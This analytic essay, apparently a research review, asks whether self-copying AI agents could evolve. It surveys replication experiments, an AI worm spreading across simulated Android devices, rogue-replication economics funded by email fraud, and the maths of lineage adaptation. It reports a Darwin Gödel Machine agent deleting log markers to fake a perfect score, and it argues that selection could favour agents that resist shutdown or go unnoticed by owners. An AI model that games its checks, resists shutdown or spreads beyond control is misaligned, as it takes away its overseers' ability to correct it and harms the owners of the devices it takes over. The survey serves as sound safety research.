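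Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this ancestor. Given a description of the box, five of nine leading models also wrote genomes that worked for at least two generations, as did two open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran in compressed form on local machines succeeded.

To test whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started with an ancestor that copied itself badly. Its learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the weights) was so low that only about 5.5 percent of offspring were exact copies. In this next genome, 48 comment lines set the learning rate, the size of the network and similar values, so a mutation there could change how a model trained without breaking the program.

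Each of 100 models received a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. A model whose own training cost C trillion could spend the rest on offspring at 1 trillion each, so it had

k = 40 − C

offspring, rounded down. The ancestor's training cost 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 of them at random for the next generation, without scoring them.

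The population nearly failed at first, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models in generations 1 to 3 could reproduce. By generation 16, exact copying had risen to 92 percent because of two mutations. Each deleted the line break between two comment lines, which disabled both lines. One mutation widened the network, and the other made the learning rate 2.5 times higher. The ancestor had 2 exact copies among its 24 offspring, while a model with both mutations had 21 among 25. All 88 working models in the last generation carried both mutations. This was fast natural selection by Lewontin's test, but it repaired a fault that Hintze had deliberately built in, and agents that copy files don't have this fault.

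In an earlier run, the box chose parents by how fast they trained. A mutant with ruined settings barely trained, so it counted as extremely fast. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 parent places, and in generation 18 the population died out because the mutant's offspring couldn't copy themselves. The run is a small example of breeding for the wrong trait, since a sterile variant couldn't have taken over if the number of working offspring had determined which variants reproduced.

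### What selection ignores

Hintze also followed single lineages for up to several hundred steps. At each step, the best of several offspring replaced the parent, even if it was worse than the parent. One lineage carried a controller for a simple game in which an agent has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The controller was a line of 64 letters, one for each combination of four sensors and two bits of memory. The training code was designed to blur only these letters, so about 4 of the 64 changed in each offspring while the rest of the genome usually stayed intact.

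The controller's score rose from 47.5 percent to 80 percent in eight steps and reached 100 percent at step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor. An ordinary program that mutated the same 64 letters raised the score about as fast, so the improvement did not require a language model.

Hintze warns that someone could breed a small replicator to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. The worry is reasonable, but the game made evolution easy by giving a controller credit for each block it handled correctly. Breaking into a machine often earns no credit for partial success, and Avida's programs never evolved their hardest function when simpler functions earned no reward.

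Traits that selection ignored decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts that didn't affect its fitness, and 26 of them mutated within 300 steps. The copying machinery in the controller lineage also deteriorated, because selection acted only on the game score. An early mutation doubled the cost of a copy, and at step 97 the blurring code damaged itself and could no longer write three of the twelve letters it used. In another lineage, where selection did act on the cost of a copy, that cost fell more than 20,000-fold.

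An agent's safety instructions might decay in the same way if they had no effect on how many copies it left. But the decay in these lineages came from copying errors, which ordinary file copying doesn't introduce. Instructions and trained habits would last until someone edited the files or retrained the model. Retraining for another purpose could damage them by accident, as Irregular's results suggest.

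### Weights that stopped mutating

In another set of experiments, Hintze used the model's weights as the genome. Each model now wrote out a string that served as a program, which copied the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as its offspring. The string also contained a controller for the falling-block game, and models with better controllers had more offspring. No model had to train again, so producing a new generation required only copying files.

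Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Each population had 100 models, each with 10,761 weights. A copy had about one changed weight on average at the highest rate, and about one copy in 31 had any change at the lowest. The ancestor's controller handled half of the blocks correctly, and the working models improved to an average of only 57 to 60 percent at every rate.

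At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them, which biologists call mutational meltdown. The copying program took up 1,430 of the string's 2,030 bytes, so most mutations that changed the string damaged that program rather than the controller. The successful lineage in the previous experiment had avoided this by confining its mutations to the controller.

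Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived because they independently evolved a way to stop mutating. In these populations, nearly every working model wrote "#0" in the middle of the line of code that changed the weights. Python treats everything after a # as a comment, so the rest of the line did nothing and every copy was perfect.

### Why selection lowers mutation rates

A variant that stops mutating gains at once, because none of its copies are broken. Suppose a mutating variant and a non-mutating one make copies equally fast, but a share q of the mutating variant's copies don't work. Each generation, the odds of the non-mutating variant grow by a factor of 1/(1 − q), so its growth advantage is

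s = −ln(1 − q) per generation.

If q is 10 percent, s is about 0.105, and a non-mutating variant that starts as one model in 100 makes up half the population after about 44 generations. Mutation also produces improvements, which could eventually outweigh the losses, but they are rare, and the mutating variant may disappear before one appears.

Living things never reach a mutation rate of zero, because accurate copying takes resources and, once the rate is very low, reducing it further helps so little that chance outweighs selection. These limits don't apply to software. To keep populations from ceasing to evolve, Hintze ran 80 more in which any model identical to its parent had a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out. He concludes that evolution among self-copying language models may limit itself.

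That conclusion fits populations that make blind changes to their own weights. It fits less well if agents test their edits before passing them on, because they would have few broken copies and so would gain little by giving up change. It also fits open-weight agents less well, because people keep supplying new versions. If people stopped, a population with perfect copying would be in the same position as Conficker.

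### Teaching a model from scratch

A real language model contains far more information than it could write out in one string. Hintze therefore tested whether a model could train its offspring, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small Alibaba model with 0.6 billion weights. The parent generated text on no particular subject. A child model that started with random weights then learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word). The child also trained regularly on the genome, the program that carried out this procedure.

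The genome was the easy part. After about a billion tokens of training, most of the genomes that the child wrote out worked. To measure its general ability, Hintze calculated

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

on seven benchmarks and took the average. Recovery is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for one as good as its parent. After 2 billion tokens it was about one third. The best-fitting curve levels off at 0.41, but a straight line fits the results about as well, so it isn't clear how much further training would help. Hintze measured only one generation and expects each later one to lose more.

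Training this child took about two days on a rented data-center processor, which cost $100 to $200, or about three days on a consumer graphics card. A better child, trained on 10 billion tokens, would need 10 to 16 days. Hintze calculates that training a population of 100 such children would take four and a half years on one consumer card, and calls evolving a population of good copies infeasible for now.

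It looks more feasible for someone with money, since at the same prices 100 rented processors could produce one generation in about ten days for $50,000 to $100,000. But there would be little reason to pay for it, because anyone with an open model's weights needs only minutes to copy everything the model has learned. Qwen3-0.6B was also too small to write its own genome, so Hintze had to train it to output a memorized one. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times larger.

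### Copying and then fine-tuning

The most likely way for open-weight agents to reproduce with variation is for someone, or the agent itself, to copy the weights and fine-tune the copy. People already do this every day on Hugging Face. Hintze describes, but didn't test, a version in which each model also passes on the text that its copies train on, and that text changes from one generation to the next.

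Hintze concludes that large models are not on the path to Darwinian evolution, because teaching them is expensive and loses knowledge, while blind changes to their weights break them. This argument has a serious gap, because copying and fine-tuning a model avoids both problems. The copy preserves what the parent knew, and training adjusts the weights toward better performance on some task. Hintze would call this Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution, but the name doesn't affect whether some variants leave more copies than others.

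The most similar experiment that Hintze cites made almost no progress. In *EvoMerge*, Jiang (2024) merged models with 7 billion weights to produce offspring and used fine-tuning as the mutation. Five generations raised the best average benchmark score from 74.74 to 74.83. Another five-generation run ended 0.02 points below its best starting model, and a six-generation run ended 0.01 points above its own. These results show that repeated copying and fine-tuning doesn't guarantee improvement, though there may have been little left to gain, because all the fine-tuning used the same data and at least one starting model was already the product of repeated merging and tuning.

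Other researchers have bred adapters, which are much smaller than whole models. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) began with ten adapters for a model with 2 billion weights, each trained on a different kind of material. They blended pairs of adapters, added random noise and favored the ones that did best on 200 examples of a new task. Accuracy rose by up to 54.8 percent over the best starting model, and the process ran on one consumer graphics card. Selection can therefore combine existing skills quickly and with little hardware, even without further training. Variety for selection to act on already exists, as Hugging Face hosts more than 170,000 specialized models of this kind, according to the paper.

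Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) kept training their adapters between rounds of selection in *PopuLoRA*. Four "teacher" adapters wrote programming problems and four "student" adapters tried to solve them, all using the same unchanged model with 7 billion weights. A teacher's reward rose as its student failed more often, but was zero if the student never succeeded. Every ten training steps, offspring of the better adapters replaced the weakest teacher and the weakest student. Making these offspring took seconds, and they matched their parents after 10 to 20 steps of training. The inheritance was Lamarckian, because the offspring kept much of what their parents had learned.

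On a set of recent competition problems, these adapters solved 27.0 percent on average. A single adapter that had trained by writing and solving its own problems solved 17.3 percent. Its problems had drifted toward trivial exercises, such as multiplying a number by three. But selection explains only part of the difference, because one teacher and one student, with no population, also beat the single adapter on most tests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also say that new behavior came from the training, not from mixing or mutating adapters.

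### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent's scaffold can evolve while its weights stay fixed. This happens in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding system that Boudry and Müller's group disagree about. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a command line and a basic file editor. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Another model studied the parent's failures and suggested an improvement, and the parent edited its own code to produce a new agent. The system tested this agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

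An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (p − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where p is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth, if neither has offspring yet. After the better agent has nine working offspring, the two are about equally likely. The formula keeps weaker agents in play, and this helped. The ancestors of the best agent included two that scored worse than their own parents.

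After the experiment had produced 80 new agents, the best one solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs, up from 20 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When the original agent did all the editing, the best SWE-bench score was 39 percent, and when only the latest working agent could reproduce, it was 23 percent. The improvements included replacing a few words in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

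Sensible edits produced working agents far more often than random changes did. About 51 percent of the new agents could still edit code, whereas all 17 mutated copies of Hintze's first ancestor were broken. But the SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per new agent.

An inherited change to an agent's scaffold can be valuable with one model and almost worthless with another. Zhang and colleagues' best Polyglot agent evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini. When they moved it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8 percent, barely above the original agent's 35.6 percent on the same model. Their best SWE-bench agent kept a large advantage on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5 percent of the tasks, against 19.0 percent for the original agent.

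In a side experiment, the researchers selected for agents that didn't pretend to have used their tools. The system put markers in the log whenever an agent used a tool, and counted it as pretending if the agent wrote those markers itself. One agent cheated by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score. Another reduced the pretending without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. A breeder who looked only at the scores would have kept the agent that cheated, which supports Müller and his co-authors' warning about judging complex AI by its outward behavior.

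In other respects, the experiment supports Boudry's view of it as breeding, since the agents couldn't change the rule for selecting parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems that leave more to the agents, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can also edit their procedure for modifying themselves. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a job and so needs no generations, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole lines of descent. That measure is closer to biological fitness, although people still decide what counts as performance.

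### Storage space as the selection signal

According to the main argument, selection will favor agents that gather resources. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around that trait in *Survival is the Only Reward*. They ran three lineages, named Terese, Miri and Katalin, all starting from the same Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Each worked in a simulated computer network, with instructions to find and free up storage space for future backups. The model explored the system, listed possible strategies and wrote code to carry one out, with up to three chances to correct an error.

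The only signal was the change in available space. If an attempt gained space, all its steps went into the training data, and otherwise none did. Once there were about 4,500 examples, the researchers fine-tuned a new version on them to replace the old one. Each lineage went through 13 versions. After the first five, the Terese lineage trained on all its earlier data, Miri only on data from its three latest versions, and Katalin only on data from its three most successful earlier versions.

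In separate tests, Terese went from freeing 3.1 percent of the total space to 16.6 percent, with more than half of the gain coming from the first round of fine-tuning. Miri rose from 3.4 to 9.0 percent. Katalin rose from 4.3 to 11.6 percent by version 10 but fell back to 5.7 percent by version 13. Dodgson and colleagues blame this decline on its training method, which kept strategies that had worked well in particular circumstances. But by version 5, when all three had trained the same way, Terese already freed twice as much space as Miri. With only one lineage per method, luck could account for much of the difference.

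The strategies that lasted included housekeeping such as clearing caches and managing files. Later versions of Terese also ran familiar methods on several machines at once, and Katalin turned to strategies about security and access. All three lineages dropped or merged far more strategies than they invented. This resembles the adapter experiments, where selection mostly improved how the models used skills they already had.

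The models also learned to fail on their first attempts. The share of Terese's code that ran rose from 21 to 85 percent, but by version 6 none of its first attempts worked. Dodgson and colleagues think the models wrote faulty code deliberately because the error messages gave them useful information. A simpler possibility is that failing first spread because it produced more training data. A successful attempt went into the training data whole, including any errors along the way, so one that failed first and succeeded later contributed more examples than one that worked immediately. Failing first could have spread this way whether or not it helped to free any space.

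The experiment doesn't show natural selection for acquiring resources, despite the paper's title. Dodgson and colleagues write that the reward keeps the agent in existence, but they replaced each version on schedule however much space it had freed. Katalin got a thirteenth version even though its twelfth had collapsed. No copies competed for the storage, and nobody used the freed space to run more copies. People wrote the rule for what to keep, and the instructions named the goal from the start.

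The experiment does show how easily someone can breed a model for gathering resources. One round of fine-tuning more than tripled the space that Terese freed. The skill carried over to Windows machines, where version 13 freed 15.7 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the original model. The method is also close to the one Hintze left untested. Each version passed on a set of training examples, new attempts changed that set, and results in the simulated network determined what stayed in it.

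An experiment would test the main argument only if a lineage's success also determined how many working copies it left. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that money could replace storage as the signal, and that an agent could use it to buy more storage and computing power. If agents spent their earnings on running more copies of themselves, those that earned more would multiply faster without anyone having to choose them.

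## Copying onto cheap devices: how fast a population could grow

How fast a population grows depends on how long a copy takes to produce another working copy. In most of the breeding experiments, a surrounding program started each new model, so those experiments provide little evidence of how long this takes. Other researchers have measured how much of the copying agents can do themselves.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 paper by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested leading models on 201 tasks in four areas of self-replication: acquiring resources, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, starting copies on new machines and keeping them running. No model could do everything. The best ones did consistently well at obtaining computing power but struggled to put copies on it and to keep their access. One task tested whether an agent could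 place copies on a network of machines, and whether each copy could then do the same. Growth depends on that second step, because a copy that can't copy itself leaves no descendants.

Anyone can download open weights, which removes one of the four obstacles. By 2026, agents were completing the whole cycle in test networks. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes copies that went on copying themselves across deliberately vulnerable machines, and Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a university prototype that ran on the computing power it had taken.

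### Anthropic's tests on household devices

Those demonstrations used the powerful processors that language models normally need. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small open-weight models could self-replicate using household devices instead. Their work at Anthropic included three main tests.

In the first, a model with 9 billion weights had to get a trained model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. Mirai needed a person to do this kind of work.

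In the second test, the researchers examined whether cheap devices could run a capable model at all. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, they split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes.

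The third test most resembled a spreading population. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and put a worm driven by a language model on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Small error rates compound, so if a copy needs ten steps and each works 90 percent of the time, all ten work only 35 percent of the time.

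Five trials are too few to give a precise success rate, since four successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. The test also gives little evidence about whether a line of copies would keep working for dozens of generations, because going from one machine to eight takes only three doublings.

### How much the tests prove

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login.

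The first two objections matter less for open-weight models than they may seem to, because anyone who has the weights can launch an agent and tell it to spread. Every worm in the historical record started that way. The experts Live Science consulted were also more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI acting on its own. The missing login is a better objection, because a login would slow or stop copying on many real devices. Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound.

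The most serious limitation is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. The simulated devices were too small for it, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. Whoever controlled that server could have stopped the spread by switching it off, much as defenders cut Conficker off from its creators. It isn't clear that any of the copies could have copied itself again without the server. Zhou and Freeman themselves write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

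Their warning therefore rests on a forecast. They tracked how fast small open-weight models had improved and extended the trend to predict that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate. The forecast is plausible because small models have improved quickly for years, but it only covers performance on these tests, which used machines without logins.

Even a "small" model with 30 billion weights is too large for the memory of one TV box. Stored at half a byte per weight, it takes up about 15 gigabytes, nearly four times what the box has. Saxton, who writes about AI security, tested what would fit on a cheap device, using a single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that already ran part of his house. A Gemma model with 1 billion weights ran well, at about 13 tokens per second, while the board carried on with its normal work. The version with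 4 billion weights needed an estimated 3.6 gigabytes, more than the 3 gigabytes the board had free.

The model that fitted was not very capable. Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for any others. When he asked for the garage light, which wasn't on the list, the model wrote a command to switch it on. So for now, a model capable enough to spread has to run across many devices at once or on someone else's bigger machine.

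### What sets the doubling time

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days, but rough arithmetic shows that this figure could vary.

At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day. If an agent has to write 30,000 tokens to find and set up one new device, each device takes most of a day, and the 15 needed for a complete copy take 13 days. The agent could shorten this greatly by writing a script after its first success and reusing it on every device of the same kind. A model that fitted on one device and ran as fast as Saxton's would write the same 30,000 tokens in under 40 minutes. So if models that small ever become capable enough, doubling times could fall from days to hours.

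Sending the files would be a smaller part of the delay. Over a connection of 10 megabits per second, Saxton's model takes about ten minutes to copy, and a 13-gigabyte version of the larger model takes about three hours.

A doubling time of days is very slow for a worm (Slammer's was 8.5 seconds) but fast compared with how quickly people clean up their devices. If the population doubled every three days when no copies were lost, a single copy running across 15 devices would grow to occupy 3 million in under two months. That is about as many devices as the four botnets seized in March 2026 had infected. To stop the growth, defenders would have to remove about a fifth of the running copies every day, whereas Conficker lost 37 percent of its machines in a typical year.

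But splitting a model across devices makes it fragile. If each box has a 2 percent chance per day of being unplugged or restarted, a copy split across 15 boxes gets through the day intact only 74 percent of the time. Losing 26 percent of the copies daily would more than cancel a three-day doubling time, so the population would shrink even if defenders did nothing. An agent could avoid this by keeping spare boxes or replacing missing pieces quickly, but both would slow its growth. A copy that fits on one device would face only the 2 percent daily risk.

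### What a copy must earn or take

A copy that can't take over other people's devices has to pay for computing power. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers agents outside anyone's control that earn money, spend it on computing power to run more copies, and repeat the process. METR found no decisive barrier to this at large scale. Agents that took over 5 percent of the fraud in which criminals impersonate a company's managers or suppliers by email would collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR thought the population could reach thousands or even millions of "human-equivalents", each able to do one person's work.

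The growth of a paying population follows a simple formula. If a copy earns e dollars a day, costs c dollars a day to run, and needs K dollars to start another copy, then

doubling time = 0.693 × K / (e − c).

According to Hintze, renting a data-center processor costs $100 to $200 for two days, which suggests that c is about $75 a day. If a copy earns $90 a day and a new one needs a day's rent in advance, the population doubles every three and a half days. If earnings fall to $76, doubling takes 52 days, and below $75 the copies can't cover their rent. Earnings would probably fall as the population grew, because more copies would be competing for the same customers or victims.

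Total income therefore limits the population. Suppose the fraud brings in $200 million a year. If a processor rents for $50 to $100 a day, that is enough for 5,500 to 11,000 processors. One processor can run several agents at once from a single set of weights, so METR's lower figure of thousands looks reasonable for a population funded by this fraud alone. To reach a million human-equivalents, each processor would have to do the work of roughly 90 to 180 people, or the agents would need much more income.

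METR also concluded that governments would probably find it impractical to shut down such a population if the agents hid their computers well, according to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. Yet METR gave a separate danger threshold for this threat a lower priority than testing general autonomy and the ability to adapt. That choice is easy to defend, since an agent that can run a profitable business in hiding for months would be dangerous in many other ways too.

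Household devices change these economics because their owners pay for the electricity. Suppose each of the 15 TV boxes draws 5 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Together, the boxes use about 27 cents of electricity a day. At a dollar per million tokens, their daily output would sell for about 3 cents. These prices are only illustrative, but a population like this would have trouble covering its power bill by selling its work, so it would have to take what it needs without paying.

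Selection would favor different traits in copies that rent their machines and copies that run on stolen devices. Among copies that rent, it favors those that make money, honestly or not, and a payment company can cut off their income by closing their accounts. Copies on stolen devices have no accounts to close, and selection favors those that go unnoticed, because an owner whose television becomes slow may unplug the box. Saxton's small model left enough of the board's capacity free for its normal work to continue, and the board warmed from 54 to 68 degrees, which few owners would notice.

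### Growth without adaptation

None of this growth requires evolution. If the copies are identical, a patch that stops one will stop every copy on the same kind of device. A language model can still respond to its surroundings, as the 9-billion-weight model did when it worked out how to use unfamiliar hardware, but the next copy has to start again unless the model passes on what it worked out.

Leaving notes takes fewer resources than any other way of passing something on. In Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones, though that best result may be partly due to luck. The weights stayed the same, so this was Lamarckian inheritance through the scaffold.

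If a copy makes one attempt every two days, raising its success rate from 45 to 84 percent would shorten the population's doubling time from 3.1 days to 1.7. Copies with notes would then have a growth advantage s of about 0.195 per day over copies without them, enough to go from 1 copy in 10,000 to half the population in 47 days. Within the experiment, though, later copies did better because they received better notes, so the rise is not evidence of selection and belongs to the second term in Price's equation.

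A copy on a household device could also rewrite its instructions, tools and scripts, since these are small text files. Changing its weights is much harder because training needs far more memory than running the model. Running a compressed model takes roughly half a byte per weight. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes, because the training program stores a gradient for each weight, two running averages and usually a second, more precise copy of the weight. The 26-billion-weight model would therefore need 416 gigabytes, and the 15 boxes have 60 gigabytes in total. Even a 1-billion-weight model would need 16 gigabytes, four times what Saxton's board has.

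Training an adapter takes far less memory than training the whole model, because most of the weights stay fixed, and such a board might just have enough to train one for a 1-billion-weight model. Time would then be the main constraint. Saxton's model read text at 37 tokens per second, and training on a token takes up to about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. The storage-seeking models described earlier were fine-tuned on about 4,500 examples. At 1,000 tokens per example, that would take the board about four days. In that time, an untrained rival lineage that doubled every three days would grow 2.6-fold. If training made the lineage grow 25 percent faster, it would catch up about 17 days after training ended, and its descendants would inherit the adapter without retraining. However, a model that can't keep to a list of three devices is unlikely to choose its own training examples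 well.

Zhou and Freeman mention that an AI worm could carry its weights with it or download them again from a public site. With downloading, the parent would not have to send a large file, but each new copy would start from the public version, without any changes the parent had made to its own weights. The site could also remove the file.

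## A model of how fast AI lineages could adapt

On a cheap device, copying an agent might take three days and retraining it four. How much each round of copying or learning achieves determines whether a lineage does better by multiplying unchanged or by stopping to learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the two mathematically. It calculates how many generations a population needs to adjust after its surroundings suddenly change.

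### The cost of unsuitable behavior

Each copy in the model takes one of two actions, and only one of them works in any generation. For example, copies might find their next machine by either renting a server or borrowing an idle home computer. If renting works in a given generation, every copy that tried to rent leaves m copies and the others leave none. Renting works with probability p, and lineages differ in f, the share of their copies that try to rent.

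A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time it failed. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if f equals p. With any other f, it loses

regret = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

in growth per generation. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret. The expression on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. A gambler who bets according to the wrong odds loses growth in the same way.

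Suppose renting used to work half the time and suddenly starts working 90 percent of the time. A lineage that still rents half the time has a regret (Δ in Lo and Zhao's notation) of about 0.37. This is also the growth advantage, per generation instead of per day, of a lineage that already rents 90 percent of the time. Over many generations, the second lineage's size relative to the first grows by an average of 44 percent per generation.

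### Selection, learning and search

Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behavior, so the population adapts only as the suited lineage replaces the other. Once the suited lineage is common, regret shrinks at a rate of 2Δ, or 0.74, so it roughly halves each generation. (The 2 appears because a small gap between f and p causes regret proportional to the square of the gap.) But a suited lineage that starts as a share q of the population first needs about ln(1/q) / Δ generations to become common. That is about 37 generations if it starts as one copy in a million, and if it is absent, the population never adapts.

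Under Lamarckian evolution, the unsuited lineage also learns and passes on what it learned. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behavior and the best behavior, and regret shrinks at a rate of −2 ln(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, the rate is 1.39. Over four generations, the share of copies that rent rises from 50 percent to 70, 80, 85 and then 87.5 percent, which removes 99 percent of the regret. Selection alone would take about 45 generations. Learning avoids the long delay because the population doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to multiply.

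Lamarckian evolution has the higher long-run rate only if λ exceeds 1 − exp(−Δ), which is 0.31 here. In Lo and Zhao's own example, the probability moves from 0.4 to 0.6 and the suited lineage starts at one in 10,000. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99 percent of the regret. Learning with λ = 0.1 reduces this to 22 generations, but learning with λ = 0.01 increases it to 223. Slow learners improve enough to weaken the suited lineage's advantage, which delays its takeover.

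In agent-directed evolution, the agent also searches. Before each round of learning, it makes n variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and that one goes on to learn. Search adds 2G to the Lamarckian rate, where G measures the average gain from the best variant. On the easiest problems ρ is 1, so a single variant can close nearly the whole gap, and

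G = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Five variants give G = 2.28 and a total rate of 5.95. One or two generations then usually remove 99 percent of the regret.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar existing system, AIDE². An outer loop rewrites a research agent's code, tests the result on AI research tasks and keeps the improvements. The run lasted eight days, according to *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

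In the model, adding variants always helps, but each one helps less than the one before. Lo and Zhao mention the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran in parallel for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. Even on the easiest kind of problem, 10,000 variants add only about four times as much to the rate as five do. On a harder problem, where no variant can close more than half the gap, five variants give a total rate of 2.48, and no number of variants could raise it above 2.77.

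An agent that pays for its own search should therefore search less on hard problems. Lo and Zhao calculate the number of variants that minimizes total cost when λ is 0.1 and each variant costs a twentieth as much as a round of learning. That number is nine on the easiest problems, five when ρ is 0.5 and three when ρ is 0.2. This would matter for self-funding agents like the automatons, which can run out of money.

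### From generations to days

Lo and Zhao treat one cycle of improving a model or agent as a generation of AI. Cycles have no fixed length, so the table converts the renting example into time under three assumptions about how long a cycle takes. An agent that rewrites its own scripts might finish a cycle in a day. Three days is the doubling time assumed earlier for household devices, and 90 days would suit a developer that releases a new model every quarter. In each case, one copy in a million is well suited at the start.

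| How the population adapts | Long-run rate | Generations to remove 99% of regret | 1 day each | 3 days each | 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.74 | about 45 | 6 weeks | 4½ months | 11 years |
| Inherited learning (λ = 0.5) | 1.39 | 4 | 4 days | 12 days | 1 year |
| Learning plus five variants (ρ = 1) | 5.95 | 1 or 2 | 1–2 days | 3–6 days | 3–6 months |

These comparisons assume that a generation of copying takes as long as a generation of learning, which is unrealistic for many agents. Suppose a script can copy an agent in an hour, but retraining takes four days. Then 45 generations of copying take less than two days and four rounds of retraining take 16 days, so selection alone would be much faster. Learning is faster again if the agent only has to edit a memory file, which takes seconds. So learning is probably still faster for changes to scaffolds, but may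 not be for changes to weights on slow hardware.

When learning is fast, selection has little effect. In the renting example, the suited lineage loses its advantage as the others catch up, and typically grows from one copy in a million to only 1.7 in a million. The population's behavior changes completely, even though hardly any lineage replaces another. Nearly all of the change is in the second term of Price's equation.

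Open-weight agents are probably closer to this case than to the Darwinian one, because owners fine-tune them, agents keep notes, and useful tools spread between lineages. Selection would then mainly affect which changes last. An agent can learn something that improves its score on a test but reduces how many copies it leaves.

### Adapting toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also analyze a faulty evaluator, a benchmark that rewards agents for renting 80 percent of the time when 90 percent would be best. The learning lineage approaches 80 percent as fast as it would have approached 90, and making more variants gets it there sooner. Its benchmark score keeps improving, but its true regret levels off at 0.037, a tenth of the original value.

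Selection still favors the lineage that rents 90 percent of the time, but its advantage is now only a tenth as large, so selection takes longest to correct a target that is nearly right. With this smaller advantage, a lineage that starts as one copy in a million needs about 375 generations to become common, or about three years at three days per generation.

Lo and Zhao conclude that independent evaluation has to keep pace with self-improvement. That is sensible advice, but their model measures "true" performance by the number of copies a lineage leaves, which may not be what people want. If owners train their agents to accept being switched off, and agents that resist leave more copies, then obedience is the wrong target by this measure, and selection would favor resistance.

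The arithmetic for this case is the same as for renting. If obedience lowers a lineage's growth rate by 0.037 per generation, a disobedient lineage that starts at one in a million needs hundreds of generations to take over, which gives people time to find it. It needs dozens if the reduction is ten times as large. The size of the reduction has to be measured because it can't be derived from the model.

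### What if changes often make things worse?

The model leaves out mutation, and its agents never get better at learning or searching. It also assumes that every variant and every round of learning moves toward the target, whereas real attempts often fail. Only about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could still edit code, and five generations of merging and fine-tuning in EvoMerge achieved almost nothing.

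In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models programs that design their own successors, which may be better or worse than themselves. People decide how much computing power each program gets. Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, and it falls forever if every program designs only successors slightly worse than itself. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants grows, so a mediocre program that designs good successors can do better than an excellent one that designs bad ones.

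Exact copying changes this result. Harris assumes that every program has a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes exact copies of itself. If there is also an upper limit on fitness, average fitness must converge to the highest value that any line of descent can approach. Suppose a program leaves 30 successors, of which 27 are useless and three are locked copies. Those three leave 90 locked copies in the next generation, so the lineage keeps growing despite the failures.

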